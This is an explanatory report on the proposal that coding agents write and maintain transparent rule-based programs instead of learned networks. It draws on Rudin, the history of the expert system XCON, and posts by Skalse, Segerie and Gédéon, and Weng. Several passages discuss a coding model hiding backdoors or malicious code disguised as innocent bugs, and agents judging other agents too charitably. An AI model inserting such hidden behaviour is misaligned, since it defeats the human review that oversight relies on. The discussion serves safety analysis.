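# Can AI agents build and maintain transparent programs in place of learned networks?

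## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Most AI systems now in wide use are learned networks, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them. Instead of a person setting the weights by hand, a training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The finished network may translate a contract or steer a robot arm very well, but it contains no explicit statement of why it gave one output and not another.

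A written program is source code, or a set of rules, that makes decisions with no neural network running inside it. Payroll software works this way. For harder tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, programmers mostly gave up on writing the rules. Some safety researchers and engineers now propose to have coding agents write them. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and revises it over many steps. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual working conditions, in which the agent edits a real codebase over dozens of steps while seeing only part of it. Under the proposal, the agent would write a readable program to do a job that a learned network does now, and would then maintain that program.

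A coding agent is itself an opaque learned network. The LessWrong post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023) argues that a reader can still check the program it writes, just as a reader can check a proof without trusting the mathematician. Its example is medical advice. Training can make a language model unlikely to recommend homeopathy, but nobody can try every possible prompt. If the model instead writes a rule-based program that gives the advice, a reader might be able to verify that the program never recommends homeopathy, whatever the input. This works only if the reader can follow the program, and it is worth doing only if the program gives decent advice.

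### A model people can read, or an explanation beside it

A system is interpretable by construction when a person can read the model that makes its decisions. The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the standard argument against this. The added explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. Because they keep the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

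An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone and "explain" that a person will be arrested because they are black. That explanation would be false, because the original model does not use race. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls matching a model's outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching its internal steps explanatory faithfulness.

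Newer tools help by looking inside the network, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that they still rely on approximations. Probes find correlations without showing that the network uses them, and methods that break the network's activity into readable features reconstruct that activity with some error. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's written-out reasoning always needs validation tests when it is used as an explanation in a critical domain. The same caution applies to whatever a coding agent writes about its program, so a reader still needs to read the program itself.

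*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) includes a line from a program that chooses among rules of thumb for which job to run next. The line multiplies each of several measurements by its own number and adds the results. If the total is above zero, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The multiplier on variability among operation times is −1.84, the largest in magnitude, so a reader can see that uneven operation times count heavily against this choice. No neural scheduler can be read this directly. But a reader can't tell from the line why the number is −1.84 rather than −1.5. When a program is interpretable by construction, its text is guaranteed to be the mechanism, but how much a person learns from the text varies. Rudin therefore describes interpretability as a spectrum and declines to give one definition for all domains.

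A few systems fit neither definition. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), an agent writes the weights of a small network directly, under instructions not to train it and to prefer weights people can understand. The result is still a neural network rather than a written program, but its weights were not set by training.

### An expert system in miniature

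People tried to replace opaque judgement with written rules long before coding agents existed. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, companies and universities built expert systems, which are programs that reach conclusions by applying rules and facts taken from human experts. An expert system has a rule base of if-then rules, a set of working facts about the current case, and an inference engine, which is general-purpose code that compares the rules with the facts and carries out the rules that apply.

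The separation is meant to make programs easier to change. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, recall that the earliest version of DENDRAL, a chemistry program, had the atomic weight of carbon built into a function, which meant rewriting the function for every new element or isotope. Once they moved such facts into a table, adding one was trivial.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a program of this general design, better known as XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. A toy version is enough to show the mechanism. Imagine a computer cabinet with ten slots and a built-in power supply good for 7 amps. These parts can go into it:

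| Part | Slots it fills | Amps it draws |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2 | 3 |
| Disk drive | 2 | 2 |
| Disk controller | 1 | 1 |
| Terminal interface | 3 | 1 |
| Fan | 1 | 1 |
| Second power supply | 2 | 0 |

The rule base has three rules, in this order:

- Controller rule: if the order has a disk drive and no controller, add a controller.
- Power rule: if the parts draw more than 7 amps and there is no second power supply, add one.
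- Approval rule: if the parts fill no more than ten slots and the order has no approval yet, approve it.

The engine goes down the list, carries out the first rule whose conditions hold, and starts again from the top. When no rule's conditions hold, it stops. Order A is for a processor and two disk drives, which fill 6 slots and draw 7 amps.

1. The Controller rule holds. So does the Approval rule, but it stands lower in the list. The engine adds a controller, and the totals rise to 7 slots and 8 amps.
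2. The Controller rule no longer holds. The Power rule, which did not hold a moment ago, now does, because the controller took the draw past 7 amps. The engine adds a second power supply, for 9 slots.
3. Only the Approval rule holds. The engine approves the order and stops.

A reader can trace back through the steps to find out why this machine has a second power supply. The reader can also do a small version of the homeopathy check and establish that no order with a disk drive will ever get approval without a controller, because the engine reaches the Approval rule only when the Controller rule has nothing left to do.

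Suppose machines built to order A overheat around the drives. The author writes a Fan rule (if the order has a disk drive and no fan, add a fan) and puts it just above the Approval rule. Order A then correctly comes out with a fan and exactly ten full slots.

Order B has a processor, one disk drive and a terminal interface. The old rules added a controller, for a total of 8 slots and 7 amps, and the engine approved the order. The new rules also add a fan, which raises the draw to 8 amps, so the Power rule adds a second supply. The parts now need 11 slots, and the engine stops without approving the order. Each of the four rules is sensible when read alone, and the Fan rule doesn't refer to power or space.

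When a rule in R1 was faulty, McDermott asked an expert what was wrong with its conditions, then modified the rule or split it in two. Here, limiting the Fan rule to orders with two or more disk drives would fix order B, but someone has to notice the problem first. Buchanan and Shortliffe, whose system MYCIN advised on infectious diseases, had assumed that an expert could always add rules without examining the rest of the rule base, and they had to qualify that assumption. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, describes the same problem with rules that people maintain by hand. A fix for case A breaks case B, another fix follows, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything.

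Real rules were also harder to read than these. One rule that McDermott prints, about fitting a terminal multiplexer, has eight conditions. The first only establishes which subtask is under way, and the rule's only action is to switch to another subtask. *OPS-5 Rules*, a University of Texas page on the language family in which R1 was written, shows an invented power-supply rule in the same style. It notes that much of the rule concerns control, meaning the order in which things happen, and that this is typical.

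### Words for what goes wrong

Order B is an example of a regression, in which a change breaks something that worked before. The standard defence is to rerun old cases after every change, which programmers now call regression testing. The MYCIN team did this as a fixed step in revising rules, running a library of test cases in batches overnight.

Churn is the share of rules or code that must change in a given period. Rewriting one of the toy rule base's four rules in a year gives an annual churn of 25%. Higher churn creates more opportunities for a regression. Churn can be high even when the rules are good, because manufacturers keep releasing new disk drives.

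Brittleness is sudden failure on cases slightly outside those a program's author foresaw. Suppose a customer orders a new kind of drive with a built-in controller. The Controller rule adds a second, useless controller, and the engine approves the order without warning. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness as one of the two major limitations in building large software. They quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had observed two years earlier that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations". McCarthy also used "brittle" for systems that are hard to expand beyond their original scope, but that is a separate problem, which churn and regressions measure better.

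The other limitation on Lenat and colleagues' list was manpower. In expert systems, much of it went into getting what experts know into a form that a program can use. The difficulty and cost of this work are known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The problem didn't arise in the toy example, which assumed that the author already knew about fans. In practice, a knowledge engineer had to draw such knowledge out of a specialist and turn it into rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe expected this to go somewhat badly, because the engineer knows far less than the specialist, and the vocabulary that specialists use with novices is probably too limited for expert performance. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people use reliably but cannot fully put into words, is even harder to extract.

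A coding agent can sometimes skip the interview. It has background knowledge from its training, and it can learn by trial and error if it has a feedback signal, meaning a test, score or label that shows whether a revision improved the program. For order A, the signal was a complaint about overheating. In a video game, it is the score, which arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing.

### How much the program replaces

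The proposal comes in three strengths, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

In the strongest version of the proposal, a program replaces the whole system. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes the entire control policy, the procedure that picks each action, then refines it with feedback or recorded data. Having the environment's rules as text is a large advantage that an agent would not have in a kitchen or a hospital. Segerie and Gédéon go furthest in *Constructability* (2024). They list a plain-code replacement for a future GPT model among the possible long-term outcomes and call it a moonshot.

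A more moderate version keeps a few learned parts and surrounds them with a program. Segerie and Gédéon expect to start here, with small specialised networks doing narrow tasks inside readable code. Weng, who is enthusiastic about policies written as code, cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, in pure Python. For robots, Weng would leave perception to small networks and put rules, tests and safety limits into code. Some existing robot systems already combine learned parts with a program in this way. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that some set-ups let the agent controlling a robot call learned policies as tools, while others do not. A reader of such a hybrid can trace how a detected obstacle led the robot to stop, but the code does not make it any clearer why the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

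The most modest version of the proposal replaces only a small classifier, a component that sorts inputs into categories. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write such a classifier one rule at a time. The classifier then makes its predictions without running a language model. On tables of data, the median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the set-up. Kumar and colleagues also cite an investigation of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers worked with agents to design simple text patterns for sorting messages, rather than have the agents sort them, because METR had found the agents too charitable in their readings of other agents' behaviour. A commenter on *Constructability* remarks that anyone who uses an AI tool to write a text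 pattern in place of a trained classifier is already doing what the post proposes.

Success at one strength of the proposal is weak evidence of success at the next. Finding ten rules that predict income well, for example, does little to show that ten thousand rules could drive a car. Some impressive work by coding agents does not count at any strength. *Embodied First Exam* describes agents that reached a 99% success rate on dexterous robot tasks, but they did so by training policies that nobody can read.

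### Four questions for the evidence

Whether agents can write the program is the easiest of the four questions to test, given a feedback signal. The test is to run the program on cases the agent did not see and count the errors. But Kumar and colleagues point out that an error rate doesn't show when a classifier is finished.

It is harder to establish whether the program covers the task, because a program can score well on average and still fail on edge cases. One commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post doubts that stacked ad hoc rules would be more robust than a trained network on a task with many edge cases, such as judging the sentiment of a text. On this view, transparency lets people understand failures when they happen but does not prevent them.

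The answer also depends on how hard the programs are to change. The toy rule base was easy to write, but its problems began with the fourth rule. A better measure of this difficulty than size is how many other rules, tests and past decisions an author must take into account to make one change safely. Weng argues that a 500-line policy with clean modules, good tests and clear logs may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may cause serious trouble later. An answer therefore needs records of programs under revision, including their churn and regressions, because a score from the day an agent finished the first version doesn't measure how hard the program is to change.

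Four rules and four hundred thousand lines may both be interpretable by construction, since in each case the text is what runs, but people may not be able to follow the longer program. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A reader can also understand every line without understanding the program, as order B showed. And the program's author may not be honest. Another commenter on *Constructability* mentions the Underhanded C Contest, which shows that a clever programmer can often hide malicious behaviour in code that looks fine, or at worst like an innocent mistake.

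## Arguments from principle for and against

Three blog posts make most of the case for having agents write readable programs. Joar Skalse's 2023 LessWrong post, which contains the homeopathy example, argues that if people can ever fully understand networks, then readable programs for the same tasks exist, and people could check them. In *Constructability* (April 2024), Segerie and Gédéon argue that agents could build such programs through small, reviewed changes. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026), Weng argues that rules used to take too much effort to maintain, and that agents make them easy to maintain.

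### Whether the programs exist

Skalse's proposal works only if a readable program for the task exists. For important tasks in general, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* gives a conditional argument:

1. Suppose people can, in principle, fully understand how a trained network does a task, such as a chief executive's job. Skalse calls this strong interpretability.
2. Anyone who fully understands the method could write it down as a program.
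3. So a readable program for the task exists.

Skalse doesn't claim to know whether a readable program could do a chief executive's job. But if none could, then nobody will fully understand a network that does the job either. So researchers who hope to fully understand networks can't dismiss the proposal by arguing that readable programs are impossible.

Step 2 requires complete understanding, but safety work may require much less. A researcher might learn enough about a network to be confident that it isn't deceiving its users, without being able to rebuild its skill at negotiating. Someone who expects networks to stay opaque can also accept every step of the argument, conclude that both projects will fail, and continue to rely on testing and monitoring.

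A commenter on the post offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume complete understanding. It compares two jobs. In the first, researchers must explain a trained network they are given. In the second, they must produce any program that does the task about as well and explain it. The second job can't be harder, because anyone who has explained the network can submit it with that explanation. It may be much easier, because researchers can choose a design that is easy to explain. I think the argument holds only if a network counts as a program, though.

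To produce a written program with no network inside, researchers would still have to turn the explanation into working code, and this may not be the easier job.

### Checking a program without trusting its author

Checking a transparent program is only partly like checking a proof. A reader checks a proof by asking whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and a computer can often do this. Some questions about a medical program can also be answered from its text, such as whether it ever recommends homeopathy. But judging whether its advice on chest pain is any good requires medical knowledge or patient data.

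When a commenter asked how anyone would know that the network writing the code was safe, Skalse conceded that in practice it must be "reasonably aligned", at least enough that people can get it to write code without hiding backdoors they can't detect. Skalse expects this to be much easier than making an autonomous agent safe, because writing software is a short-term task that doesn't require lasting goals. This reasoning is more plausible for a model that writes one program and stops than for an agent that maintains the same program for months.

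Segerie and Gédéon would confine the coding model to a laboratory and release only audited code. They admit that the code might be too large for people to audit unaided, and their working hypothesis is that they can neglect deep deception by the model. The commenter who brought up the Underhanded C Contest argues that if malicious code can pass for an innocent mistake, reviewers who want to catch all malice have to catch all bugs. No program can do that for arbitrary code, but it may be possible if a style guide severely limits what the agent can write, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's standards do for C programs.

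### Growing a program through reviewed changes

In *Constructability*, an agent submits each new feature or correction as a pull request, a proposed change that others read and test before it joins the program. The paper argues that people will understand the resulting program because reviewers understand every change. Segerie and Gédéon imagine a system that is meant to capture cobras but starts farming them instead, which reviewers would see in the code. If a program that scores CVs began to mark down applicants for feminine markers, someone could find the code responsible and remove it without retraining.

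Order B shows that a program can be unclear even when each change to it is clear. A reviewer would have approved the Fan rule, which was sensible and one line long. The CV example is also too easy, because a program could count against many women without mentioning sex by rewarding uninterrupted employment. Deleting that rule might throw out something the employer has a legitimate reason to measure. Still, a reader can see that the program rewards uninterrupted employment and can argue about whether it should.

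The AI company Conjecture argues that written code also makes it easier to assign blame. Its plan for 2025 and beyond, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, imagines a social network whose code lowers the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it. When a learned recommender does the same thing, the company running it can blame the algorithm. Conjecture wants to build AI from small, legible pieces of code, but many of these would still call a language model, so they wouldn't strictly be written programs.

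Conjecture also describes how this kind of growth goes wrong. In Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, GPT-4 writes small programs called skills and reuses them in later ones. The skills from one run include sensible ones, such as crafting a chest and mining coal, but also "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely". Each is easy to understand, but a competent programmer would have written one mining skill that takes the number of ores as an input. Conjecture uses the term "software senescence" for the point at which a program has become so complex that fixing it or adding to it is too daunting to attempt.

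Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that growth need not end this way is the chess engine Stockfish. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But Stockfish has used deep learning since 2020, so their main example of a plainly coded system is now a hybrid. They also cite Eureka, in which a language model writes short scoring rules for training robots and does so better than human experts. The robots still run on learned networks, so only the scoring rules are readable.

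For harder tasks, they estimate how much code would be needed. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, which is their figure for the size of macOS. They also forecast that by 2030 one AI developer could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work, three times their estimate of the labour in Google's codebase. These figures make writing the code look feasible, but they leave out the interactions between concepts and assume that ten lines are enough for a concept such as "petal".

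Segerie and Gédéon's own prototype suggests otherwise. They tried to recognise one class of flower, mostly daisies, with separate small networks for petals, central disks, leaves and stems, plus two tiny networks to combine the results. On a test set where guessing would score 50%, this assembly, with about 3,900 parameters in total, reached 76%. A single ordinary network with under 1,000 parameters reached 92%, making a third as many errors. They also had to sort the image segments by hand, because the language models they tried were too unreliable. One advantage of separate parts was that they could swap in a different petal network without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But every part was a learned network, so the prototype provides little evidence about plain code. They say it is unresolved whether general, human-like performance requires large connected networks or can come from something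 more modular.

### Weng's argument about maintenance

Skalse had already suggested, in reply to a commenter, that the main problem with old symbolic AI was the labour needed to build it rather than its performance. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, took a large team four years to build. A fleet of language models might put 1,000 subjective years of work into such a program over a weekend.

Weng builds a fuller argument on the same premise. Many hand-written rules worked but became too expensive to maintain as they multiplied. Weng compares maintaining an expert system by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution. A coding agent can read failures, edit the rules, rerun the tests and record what it tried, all more cheaply than people ever could. Rules that were once throwaway patches may therefore now be worth keeping.

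The central idea is coupling complexity, Weng's term for how much else an author must consider to make one change safely, including other rules, tests, program states and feedback signals. If any two rules might interact, 4 rules make 6 pairs to consider and 400 rules make 79,800. If the 400 rules are split into 20 modules of 20, and modules interact only through fixed interfaces, there are 3,800 pairs of rules inside modules and 190 pairs of modules.

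That saving is why Weng hypothesizes that modularity lets an agent maintain a larger system. The saving depends on the task dividing into parts that can be handled separately. In the computer cabinet, all the parts share the same 7 amps and ten slots, so putting fans and disk drives in separate modules wouldn't have rescued order B.

Weng expects tests and replays of old failures to help in a similar way, because the agent can run them instead of working out every consequence in advance. Rerunning a saved copy of order B would have exposed the regression. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to save, and they need maintenance too. Segerie and Gédéon admire the database program SQLite for having 590 lines of tests per line of code.

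Clearer feedback, better memory, better tools and a stronger model should also raise the complexity that an agent can handle. Weng warns that a system that keeps accumulating patches without consolidating them into simpler rules will eventually become too complex for any agent to handle.

These are working hypotheses, and Weng gives no unit for coupling complexity. Without one, it is easy to blame every failure on high coupling. A proper test would estimate the coupling first and then check whether the estimate predicts which updates go wrong.

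The historical premise is only partly right, by Weng's own account. Easier maintenance doesn't give us a way to recognise objects in photographs with plain code, and in the game Montezuma's Revenge one agent scored points only by replaying a fixed route of 86 scripted moves. In both cases the difficulty is finding a suitable form of program to maintain.

If stronger models can maintain more tangled code, they can also maintain code that no person can follow, which is a further problem for anyone who wants readable programs. Weng replies that agents' policies can often be translated into plain language, but a translation is an explanation separate from the program and has the weaknesses that Rudin described.

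Programmers have made similar claims about ordinary software. Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that with a verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining highly complex software until it works. According to an earlier entry on Willison's weblog, maintaining code, or throwing it away and starting again, is much less of a burden when the code takes little effort to produce. Dix was answering people who were unimpressed by a translation from one programming language to another, where the old program supplied the correct outputs. An agent replacing a learned network could use the network's outputs in the same way, but it would also learn to copy the network's mistakes.

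### Harder to write than to train

One commenter on Skalse's post argues that writing a readable program that has general intelligence would be fundamentally harder than training a network that has it, because every example of intelligent behaviour so far comes from a large amount of optimised computation, in brains or trained networks, and none from an expert system. The commenter adds that a model able to write such a program would already need general intelligence.

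Skalse accepts the last point but considers it harmless, because the aim is to build systems that people can trust, not to avoid general AI. Skalse says the main objection is probably true, though it is unclear to what extent, and that if intelligence is fundamentally unreadable, strong interpretability fails too. This is a fair answer to a rival who works on interpretability, but it doesn't make the program easier to write.

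Another commenter asked for a task that takes more than a day to program and on which an expert system would beat a modest network trained on GPT-4's answers. Skalse had no example, but replied that some loss of performance is acceptable in exchange for transparency, as long as the loss isn't too large.

Even if a good program exists, an agent may never find it. Skalse concedes this too, and the original post's comparison with NP supports the same point. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists widely believe that some of them are very hard to solve. Training has an advantage because it can slightly adjust millions of weights in whatever direction reduces the error. A small edit to a program often breaks it or changes nothing, so the agent depends on good guesses and informative feedback.

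### Features with no readable reason

One commenter illustrates the objection with chess, suspecting that strong play requires giving credit for random-looking features of a position simply because positions with those features tend to win. On this view, any explanation of why such a feature matters eventually comes down to the fact that it works on average.

Skalse doesn't mind this, as long as people can understand the feature itself. "When solving a maze, it's often a good idea to start from the end" is useful advice even without a deeper justification, and all knowledge rests on statistical regularities at some level. The commenter largely agrees but isn't sure what understanding a feature requires. It seems to matter that a person can see how the feature *could* help. For safety, it might be enough to tell that the feature isn't doing anything problematic.

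Segerie and Gédéon are more hopeful, because researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the learned system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that some of what AlphaZero learned can be separated into concepts that people can learn, but this may not be true of the rest.

The commenter proposes a mixed program as a compromise. Language models might write 1,000 small functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops or three pawns in front of the king, and a network would use them to evaluate the position. If the functions are useful, the network can be smaller, which leaves less to interpret. Replacing the network with a weighted sum would make the program even more readable. But there would still be no short explanation of why the program preferred one move, because a reader would have to consider 1,000 contributions, even though each one is clear.

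### Why clear lines can add up to a long program

Description length explains how this can happen. The Kolmogorov complexity of a behaviour f, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any program significantly shorter than K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. If a shorter program matched f on every input, K(f) would not be the shortest length.

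Modules and well-chosen functions shorten a program by letting it reuse code, but they can't make it shorter than K(f).

Suppose a program must answer yes or no after looking at 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^20 possible cases, or about a million, so a complete behaviour is a list of about a million answers, each taking one bit. There are too few short programs for every behaviour to have one. Fewer than one behaviour in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its list. A million bits fill about 3,300 lines of 40 characters, and with 30 facts the list would fill about 3.4 million lines, even though each entry could be as clear as "in this case, answer yes".

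Rao also estimates that a list of r if-then rules with average length l can hold on the order of r × l × log(r × l) bits. If the unknown constant is one and the logarithm is base 2, holding a million bits would take nearly 16,000 rules with four conditions each.

Useful tasks are far more regular than a random list of answers, so these figures are not estimates for medicine or driving. A program for perfect chess can be very short if it searches every continuation to the end of the game and chooses the best move, but it would take too long to be practical, even for the first move. Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time, and a program that must answer within seconds may need a great many rules of thumb in place of that search.

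The theorem is also about exact copying. A network's behaviour includes quirks and errors that a replacement has no reason to reproduce, and the theorem would hold even if the two differed on only one answer in a trillion. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough and fast enough. Nobody knows this length for most of the tasks in dispute, and no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program may be small for some tasks, but for others an agent's code could be flawless and still too long for anyone to read.

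### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates all three posts. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge helps at first, but later plateaus and even holds back progress. He argues that breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that use more computation, above all search and learning. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

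Segerie and Gédéon reply that following the lesson requires computation and search, which they would use heavily, but not deep learning. Sutton's first example supports them, since the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and little on learning. A coding agent that tries thousands of revisions and keeps the ones that score better is also searching, and it can use as much computation as its owner will buy. Sutton wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us", and an agent meets that condition.

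Sutton's second point is harder to answer. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build systems that can discover things instead of systems that contain what people have already discovered. Under *Constructability*, the deployed program would not learn continuously, and the agent that wrote it would make the discoveries. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn continuously either. The larger difference from learned networks is that Segerie and Gédéon would accept only discoveries that reviewers can follow. More computation lets an agent find more rules and test them faster, but it doesn't increase how much a human reviewer can understand.

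## Case histories of rule bases in daily use

Weng's argument depends on the historical claim that hand-written rules often worked but became too expensive to maintain as they multiplied. R1, the program that the toy rule base imitates, is the best-documented case. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called it XCON and used it in its factories from January 1980. By 1987 XCON had about 25 times as many rules as the first prototype and was getting steadily harder to change.

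### From 250 rules to 6,200

DEC let customers choose their own combinations of parts, so most of its machines were one of a kind. Technical editors checked each order by hand and worked out how the parts should fit together. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how a rule-based program succeeded. After a few days of instruction, and with two manuals, McDermott wrote a prototype in about three person-months. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders.

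Experts then reviewed R1's output and pointed out mistakes. A typical conversation produced one rule to correct the mistake and several more for related situations that the expert remembered. McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed, but it contained only about a third. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, because special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

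Six experts checked XCON on DEC's 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 76% of the orders were right. All but two of the mistakes concerned details finer than the human editors normally worked out. If only those two count, at least 96% of the orders were right. Any accuracy figure for XCON therefore depends heavily on which mistakes are counted. Giving this feedback took the experts 58 hours: eight on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others.

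People at DEC expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the order as typed in, and complaints about correct output. If each report concerned one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders.

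During the same year McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in about four person-months, cutting it from 750 rules to 500. They dropped 100 rules that only tested whether a goal had been reached and 50 that only fetched component data. They added 50 for other purposes and removed another 150 by merging duplicates, generalising and simplifying. By December the count had risen to 850. About 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed, and the other 250 gave R1 new abilities.

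R1 gained one of those abilities because a manager complained that it added missing parts to incomplete orders. DEC had wanted the program largely to do this, but factories preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. R1 therefore had to be able to configure such orders with or without adding the missing parts.

Later figures come from several sources. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) is a DEC employee's account of how the company took over the program. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history by KubeDojo, draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant, who worked on XCON at DEC. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the largest count.

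| Date | Rules (approx.) | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Three person-months of work | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | 420 component descriptions; 12 mistakes in 50 orders that autumn | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in four person-months | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | Maintenance group of 12; problem reports on 40% of orders since May | McDermott |
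| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC maintains the program itself | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | | KubeDojo |
| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | 5,500 component descriptions | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year | Soloway and colleagues |

The counts of 2,500 and 3,300 rules may both be right. Polit's count comes from a talk at a 1983 conference, later edited for print, and describes a program that handled DEC's VAX-11 computers and some other machines. According to KubeDojo, XCON could configure every system that DEC sold in significant volume by November 1983. Polit and McDermott disagree about what DEC received in 1980. Polit says it received 750 rules written in OPS4, a language nobody in the maintenance group knew. McDermott says the group learned OPS5, the successor to OPS4, and that the program had only 500 rules by June. Polit is probably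 describing the program before it was rewritten in OPS5.

Popular histories credit XCON with 95–98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year by 1986. The savings reportedly came from faster assembly, fewer free parts for customers whose machines had errors, and greater customer satisfaction, which is hard to price. If the figure doesn't subtract maintenance, the net savings were smaller. Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system but gives no amount.

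Most of the people who recorded this history had a stake in it. McDermott built R1. Barker and O'Connor, who reviewed a decade of lessons in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), were on DEC's team, and O'Connor had been R1's principal sponsor inside the company. DEC also sold computers for AI work, and Polit notes that XCON's success gave the company the image of a leading practitioner. These accounts are good evidence that the program ran every day and grew to thousands of rules, since many colleagues could have contradicted them. But we can't tell from them whether a conventional program, built with the same access to experts, would have done as well.

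### Twelve changed rules every working day

If half of 6,200 rules changed each year, DEC was changing about 3,100 a year, or 12 every working day. If 1% of those changes caused a regression, DEC would have had 31 regressions a year, or one every eight working days.

Between 1980 and 1987 the rule base grew about sevenfold, from 850 rules to 6,200, while the number of possible interactions between pairs of rules grew 53-fold. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs rose from about 361,000 to about 19.2 million. Most pairs never interact. A rule about the layout of cabinets on the floor, for example, has little to do with one about memory boards. Maintainers therefore didn't have to check every pair, but before changing a rule they had to work out which few of the other 6,199 mattered.

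The figure of one half is approximate, and it isn't clear what counts as a change. If new rules count, edits to existing rules would be closer to nine a day, because DEC was adding roughly 800 rules a year. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), describe a similar program at AT&T. They cite a DEC estimate of 40–50% a year and put the size of DEC's rule base at up to 6,000 rules. Even at 40%, DEC would have been changing about ten rules a day.

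Much of this churn would have happened however well the rules were written. DEC kept introducing new machines and options, and XCON had to configure them. Its users also kept asking it to do more, as in 1980, when new abilities accounted for about 70% of the added rules. A coding agent would face the same kinds of new products and requests. It could easily write 12 rules a day, but it would still have to find out what each one affected.

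DEC kept some changes out of R1's rules by storing the properties of each component, about eight to ten facts, in a separate database. Between September 1979 and November 1983, the number of component descriptions grew thirteenfold and the number of rules grew four- to fivefold. The descriptions grew faster partly because the first database covered only one model of computer. Still, a new disk drive that fitted existing rules needed only a new entry, just as a new element did in DENDRAL once its developers had moved atomic weights into a table. Wrong entries caused about a fifth of the problem reports in 1980, but a wrong entry is usually easier to find and correct than a bad interaction between rules.

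### Why each change became harder

In 1981 McDermott was optimistic about R1's growth, because it had gained two large abilities that nobody had planned for, with virtually no change to its existing rules. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, which cites the 1984 retrospective among its sources, agrees that adding a rule to a program of this kind was very easy, but says that the addition invariably affected what the program already did. Both accounts can be true, because a new rule can leave the text of every old rule unchanged and still change when the old rules run, as the Fan rule did in the toy example.

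Rules were hard to maintain partly because their purpose wasn't stated. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, identify this as a major problem in large rule bases and call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They were outsiders, but they were promoting a remedy and so had a reason to stress the problem.

A maintainer might find a rule that fits a blank panel whenever slot 4 is empty. The panel may direct air over the disk drives, or it may be left over from a cabinet the company no longer sells. The rule is safe to delete only in the second case, but it looks the same in both.

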